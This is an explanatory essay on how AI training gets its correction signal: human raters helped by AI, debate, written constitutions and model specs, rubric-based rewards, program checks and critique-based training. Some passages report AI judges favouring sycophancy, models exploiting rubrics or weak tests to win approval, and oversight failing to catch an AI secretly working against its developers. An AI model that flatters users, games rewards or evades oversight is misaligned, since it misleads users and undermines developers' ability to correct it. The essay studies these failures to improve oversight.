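The broadest test so far is less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception, biased answers and unsafe plans. Without help, a vote of three raters was right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The raters and the model made different mistakes, so choosing the correct answer whenever they disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

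Help from AI made people's mistakes more like the AI's. Some raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. On questions Sonnet had got wrong, raters' accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. When Gemini instead split the task into smaller questions, accuracy on questions Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both kinds of help improved accuracy on questions the AI had got right, so the losses barely showed in overall accuracy. Accuracy at recognizing detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

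This matters more for a correction signal than for ordinary office work, because raters are most useful when they catch what the AI missed, and this kind of help made them worse at it. The comparison wasn't randomized, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. The team also tried using confidence to choose between human and AI answers. On average, even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse than the more accurate of the two alone.

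Other results are more favourable. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court cases against a list of legal requirements. Those with an AI assistant generally did better than people or the assistant alone, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Help may work best when it directs people to something they can check themselves, such as a quotation or a document.

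In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% afterwards, so they were still wrong about four times in ten. A smaller rise on related topics wasn't statistically significant.

Such methods may also help less as models become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate and searching for hidden flaws in code. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

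Developers can also try to split a hard judgement into easier parts, but people may still be unable to judge some of them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether an AI system is secretly working against its developers. Experts may disagree about one part of that judgement, which is how much weight to give an experiment on a different model. Splitting helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether this holds for hard questions in alignment research is still unknown.

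## Replacing ratings with principles, AI judges and checkable results

When raters are biased or can't check an answer, a developer can get the correction signal from another source. An AI model can judge responses by written principles. A rubric can show what a score consists of by listing criteria that are scored separately. A program can test whether an answer is correct, or a critic can explain in words what is wrong with it.

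| Correction signal | Faults of ratings it removes | Faults it keeps | Faults it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge with written principles | Unstated criteria, careless raters, high cost | Biased or mistaken judgements | One judge's bias affects every comparison |
| Explicit rubric | Hidden reasons for a score | Biased grading, disputes over priorities | Training can exploit whatever the rubric omits |
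| Checkable result | Taste, flattery, disagreement between raters | Passing the check may not mean the answer is good | Neglect of qualities no program can check |
| Feedback in words | Missing explanations | The critic's biases | Misleading explanations |

### Written principles and AI judges

In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write principles and a language model uses them to judge and revise responses. According to *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026), developers can revise a principle directly but generally have to collect new ratings to change what ratings reward. However, principles leave the model a lot of latitude, because helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm in many requests and even detailed instructions seldom settle how much weight each should get.

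When a developer pools the choices of 40 contractors, their individual quirks partly cancel out. This doesn't happen when a single AI model judges every comparison, because the same quirks affect all of its choices.

Anthropic still trains its models on written principles. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company calls the constitution a crucial part of training that directly shapes how Claude behaves. The new version gives the reasons behind Anthropic's intentions, but the company warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to those intentions.

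OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has a looser connection to training. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the document is mainly for people to read, and that the company tries to keep training details out of it. OpenAI might teach a given principle through an AI judge, human ratings or some other method, so the Spec is poor evidence that principles have replaced raters.

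On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people decide and act for themselves, and taking care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The tastes that ratings pick up can therefore influence length and tone. Objectivity has more protection, because the model may give a one-sided answer if a user explicitly asks for one, but not just because the user seems likely to want one.

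*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI warns against optimizing for immediate approval, but also against deciding privately what someone "really" wants. If a user asks for help with an angry email, for example, the model can point out that she may regret sending it, but it should not treat that prediction as her decision.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Training can't cover every situation, and sometimes it accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Training on ratings has the same problems. Writing the goal down doesn't remove them, but it makes failures easier to recognize. OpenAI now publishes a set of tests that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible.

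### Who writes the principles and who can contest them

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec. Dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Outsiders can send comments or publish criticism, and OpenAI runs projects to gather public input. The company reports making many changes in response, but it decides which suggestions to accept.

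Users can change some of the model's default behaviour, but only for themselves. If someone asks the model to roast him, it should generally do so despite its default against abuse. If he asks for help making a bomb, it should refuse under a hard rule that neither users nor developers can override. People who are affected by a model but don't use it can't give it instructions.

Publishing the principles at least gives critics something specific to dispute. Mowshowitz compared the October text with the previous one and objected that OpenAI had downplayed principles such as "love humanity" and "be curious" while describing the change as stylistic. Another complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in hard cases. Outsiders can't compare two batches of unpublished ratings this way.

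Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that AI developers around the world have begun publishing model specs, but there is little independent guidance on how to write them.

An AI judge that applies a company's principles stands in for the company, a role Coyne calls extension. Its verdicts aren't evidence of what a community finds offensive, and they lack the authority that a representative group of raters might have. A company that switches from raters to principles may get more consistent judgements, but it loses a way to find out when the public disagrees with it.

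### Turning a constitution into a rubric

Gaebler and colleagues wanted a reward whose parts a developer could inspect and change. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Claude's constitution into 329 rubric items, each with a definition, a scale and the passage it came from. One item measures whether a clever argument moves the model towards breaking a hard rule. The model scores 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it wavers, and 2 if it breaks the rule or comes close to breaking it.

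Each item measures one behaviour in one direction. For example, overly harsh and overly soft feedback are separate items. On a single scale from harsh to soft, the best response would be somewhere in the middle, which a weighted sum can't reward.

The experiments used the 89 items that varied enough between responses or that the team wanted to adjust. The reward is a weighted sum:

r(y) = w₁ · g₁(y) + w₂ · g₂(y) + … + w₈₉ · g₈₉(y)

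Here g₁(y) is the grade that response y gets on the first item, and w₁ is that item's weight. To find the weights, the team showed a model the whole constitution and several responses to a prompt, and asked which response was best. They removed the winner and asked again until they had a full ranking. They chose the weights that best predicted these rankings, assuming that a response's chance of being picked next is proportional to exp(r(y)). When only two responses remain, this assumption gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

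The team did this separately for versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS with 12 to 20 billion parameters. Each model graded and ranked the responses used in its own training. For each prompt, the team picked from a small pool the response with the highest reward and trained the model to imitate it.

Changing the weights mostly had the intended effect. When the team rewarded conservative arguments more and liberal ones less, all three models moved to the right, even on topics left out of training. Rewarding helpfulness more made answers to harmful requests both more helpful and more harmful. A developer can use the weights to choose a balance between the two, but the rubric doesn't determine which balance is right.

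### When the judge rewards what the principles forbid

Claude's constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. Yet when Gemma supplied the rankings, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so if two responses had the same grades on everything else, the more sycophantic one scored higher. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

A poem may deserve praise, so praise alone doesn't count as sycophancy. To grade a response, the AI grader removed the user's opinion from the prompt and obtained a fresh answer. It scored from 0 to 4 how far the original answer had shifted from the fresh one towards what the user wanted to hear. It scored shifts in the opposite direction separately, so that a model couldn't do well just by contradicting people.

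Suppose the weight on sycophancy is 0.2. A response that changed its overall verdict to please the user, which is level 3, gains 0.6 points. If it matches an honest response on every other item, the formula predicts that the judge would prefer it 65% of the time. Unlike with an ordinary reward model, a developer can look up this weight and change it to −0.3, which lowers the figure to 29%.

The evidence that Gemma favoured sycophancy is limited, because the fit used reviews of only 100 texts for this task and the weight may partly reflect another quality that accompanies sycophancy. But Gemma had the full constitution in its prompt when it ranked the responses, so a principle against a fault evidently doesn't guarantee that an AI judge will penalize it.

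The team then trained the models again with a penalty for sycophancy. The models rated texts from 1 to 5 after the user said they liked or disliked them. In all three models, stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap between ratings given after the user expressed liking and those given after the user expressed dislike. The models were trained on reviews of poems and maths solutions, but the improvement carried over to reviews of arguments. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because the grading was imprecise.

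Spotting and correcting each bad weight by hand would be slow, so the team also fitted a version with sign constraints, where desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. The rankings still determine the size of each weight. Penalizing sycophancy had much the same effect in this version, and its rankings agreed with those of ordinary reward models nearly as closely as before.

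The constraint stops the reward from favouring sycophancy through that one item, but it allows a weight of zero, so it doesn't guarantee a penalty. Gemma's preference could still affect the reward through other items. For instance, a large penalty on harsh feedback could lower the score of an honest review of a bad poem that the user loves. Sign constraints also require someone to decide whether each behaviour is good or bad. The team left the weights on liberal and conservative arguments unconstrained.

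### What a rubric can't learn

A rubric can also block a bias by leaving out the information needed to learn it. In another test, a model had to recommend one of two jobs to a person with a woman's or a man's name. Women made up at least 90% of workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. The researchers then changed some of the preferences to favour the stereotypical choice.

Models trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotypical recommendations as this planted bias grew, and the bias spread to film recommendations. With the rubric, the share of stereotypical recommendations changed little, whether or not the signs were constrained. The rubric measures whether a person's gender changed the advice, but not which gender the advice favoured. Recommending the preschool to Ashley because she is a woman would therefore get the same grade as recommending the building site to her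 for that reason.

The comparison wasn't quite even, because the ordinary reward models learned from 400 job comparisons at each level of bias, while the rubric's weights came from 200 of these and from unbiased rankings in the other three tasks. Those rankings may have diluted the bias. The explanation is still plausible, because a weighted sum can depend only on what its items measure.

For the same reason, a rubric can't reward a merit that nobody wrote into it. Gaebler and colleagues cite work showing that models can exploit rubric rewards when developers optimize for them. In their own experiments, they selected responses from small, fixed pools. They didn't test reinforcement learning, in which a model could discover new ways to fool the grader.

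### Whether AI judges inherit human biases

An AI judge can pick up human biases from its pre-training text and from any human ratings used to train it. The job test showed a small sign of this. Before the researchers added any bias, the models' own rankings, made with the constitution in the prompt, favoured the stereotypical job in 52–58% of cases, whereas a judge that ignored names would have favoured it in 50%. The 52% result could be due to chance.

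Neither this result nor Gemma's weight on sycophancy shows where the bias came from, because all three models had been through post-training and the experiment didn't compare them with versions trained without human ratings. Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep values from pre-training, which suggests that removing raters wouldn't be enough to remove the bias. Instructing a judge to be fair may not be enough either, since the constitution already included such an instruction for sycophancy.

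Human ratings can also influence an AI judge through quality control. While refining the rubric, Gaebler's team checked revised items against Anthropic's HH-RLHF ratings. If the responses raters had preferred scored higher on an item on average than those they had rejected, or lower, the team wanted that to remain true after the revision. They also compared the finished reward with existing reward models, but warned that close agreement isn't always desirable, because those models may reward sycophancy. A developer who accepts an AI judge because it agrees with people may choose one that shares their biases.

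Sun and colleagues note that averaging across several judges reduces random variation but leaves any bias the judges have in common. Judges from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text, so their opinions could be far from independent.

### Results a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so the developer needs neither a rater nor an AI judge. The program can compare a maths answer with the known solution or run code against a set of tests, and reinforcement learning can use the result as the reward. The check doesn't depend on how confident the answer sounds or whether the user will like it. Models can also learn habits this way that developers once had to write down. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI told models to show their work on hard calculations before answering. OpenAI says current models learn to do this through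 reinforcement learning.

A check is useful only to the extent that passing it means doing the task well. When Wen and colleagues rewarded code for passing the two easiest tests, approval rose but correctness barely changed. Passing one of the tests that Sun and colleagues used says even less about how well the model did the task. The model has to play a user who asks a multiple-choice question, and a program gives full marks if the message mentions none of the answer options. This catches a simulated user who reveals the answer, but an unrelated message, such as one about the weather, would also pass.

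Tone is harder to check because no correct answer exists in advance. A program can confirm that a letter of condolence has the right name and fewer than 200 words, but whether the letter is kind depends on how a grieving person would take it. A developer could use another model to score kindness, but then the signal comes from an AI judge again.

Social acceptability is partly a question of fact, such as what share of people would find a joke offensive. Checking that share requires asking people, which brings back human ratings. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't determine whether the assistant should tell the joke, because offending 20% of listeners may be acceptable at a comedy night but not at a funeral.

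People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about questions of values. OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields such as maths, but can't by itself determine which ethical trade-offs to make. One of its examples is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI's preferred response provides the plan, and its example of a violation first asks the user to consider the ethics. Both responses could be accurate, but OpenAI prefers the first because it values intellectual freedom and doesn't want its models to be judgemental. Someone who gives more weight to public health could reasonably disagree, and no test can settle that disagreement.

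### Training on criticism

DITTO is the model mentioned earlier that Sun and colleagues trained to simulate people, using written criticism as well as scores. For each prompt, training works as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses.
2. An AI judge scores each one and explains its strengths and weaknesses.
3. The model reads each explanation and writes a revised response, which the judge scores.
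4. Training compares all 16 scores and makes the responses with above-average scores more likely.

If a draft scores 0.3 and its revision 0.7, for example, training favours the revision. The model learns to give the better response from the original prompt alone, so it needs no critic once trained. A further training step makes it better at using criticism.

The judge's criticism therefore affects which responses the model tries, but its scores still determine which ones training reinforces. If the judge favors flattery, its criticism may push the model toward more flattery, and its scores will reward the result. The model also can't dispute the criticism, so this still falls short of the norm participation that Schlangen describes.

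In one simulated negotiation, the model had to sell something for at least $17.30 to a buyer who kept offering less. Early in training, the judge criticized the model for being dismissive and never suggesting a workable deal. After 100 steps, the judge criticized its offers for having become too complicated. A low score would not have distinguished between these problems.

DITTO improved on its starting model, a version of Qwen3 already trained to follow instructions, by an average of 36%. Ordinary training on scores alone achieved about three quarters of that gain. DITTO beat ordinary training on eight of the ten tasks, but some of these differences could be due to chance because each evaluation used only 100 examples.

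Criticism seemed to help most where a single score hid something important. In the social role-plays, ordinary training made the model worse at keeping secrets, while DITTO preserved this ability better. A rubric with a separate weight for secrecy might have helped too, so the result doesn't show that the feedback had to be in words.

A small model, GPT-5-nano, judged all but one of the tasks. DITTO outscored it on nine of the ten, so DITTO is unlikely to have simply copied a more capable model. But some tasks used AI judges for evaluation as well as training, so part of the gain may reflect the judges' standards rather than people's. In an earlier check of one role-playing test, two AI judges agreed with human judges 69% and 78% of the time.

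Simulating people also differs from correcting an assistant, because a good simulation reproduces people's mistakes and rudeness. One of the ten tasks rewards the model for choosing the wrong answer that a student with a particular misconception would give. In another, the right choice is whatever a character did in a novel. DITTO's results suggest that written criticism can help a model meet a complicated standard of behaviour, but they don't show that people would find an assistant trained this way more honest or more useful.

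No person wrote any of the feedback used in training. Sun and colleagues propose, as one next step, adding human feedback to correct the biases that AI judges share.
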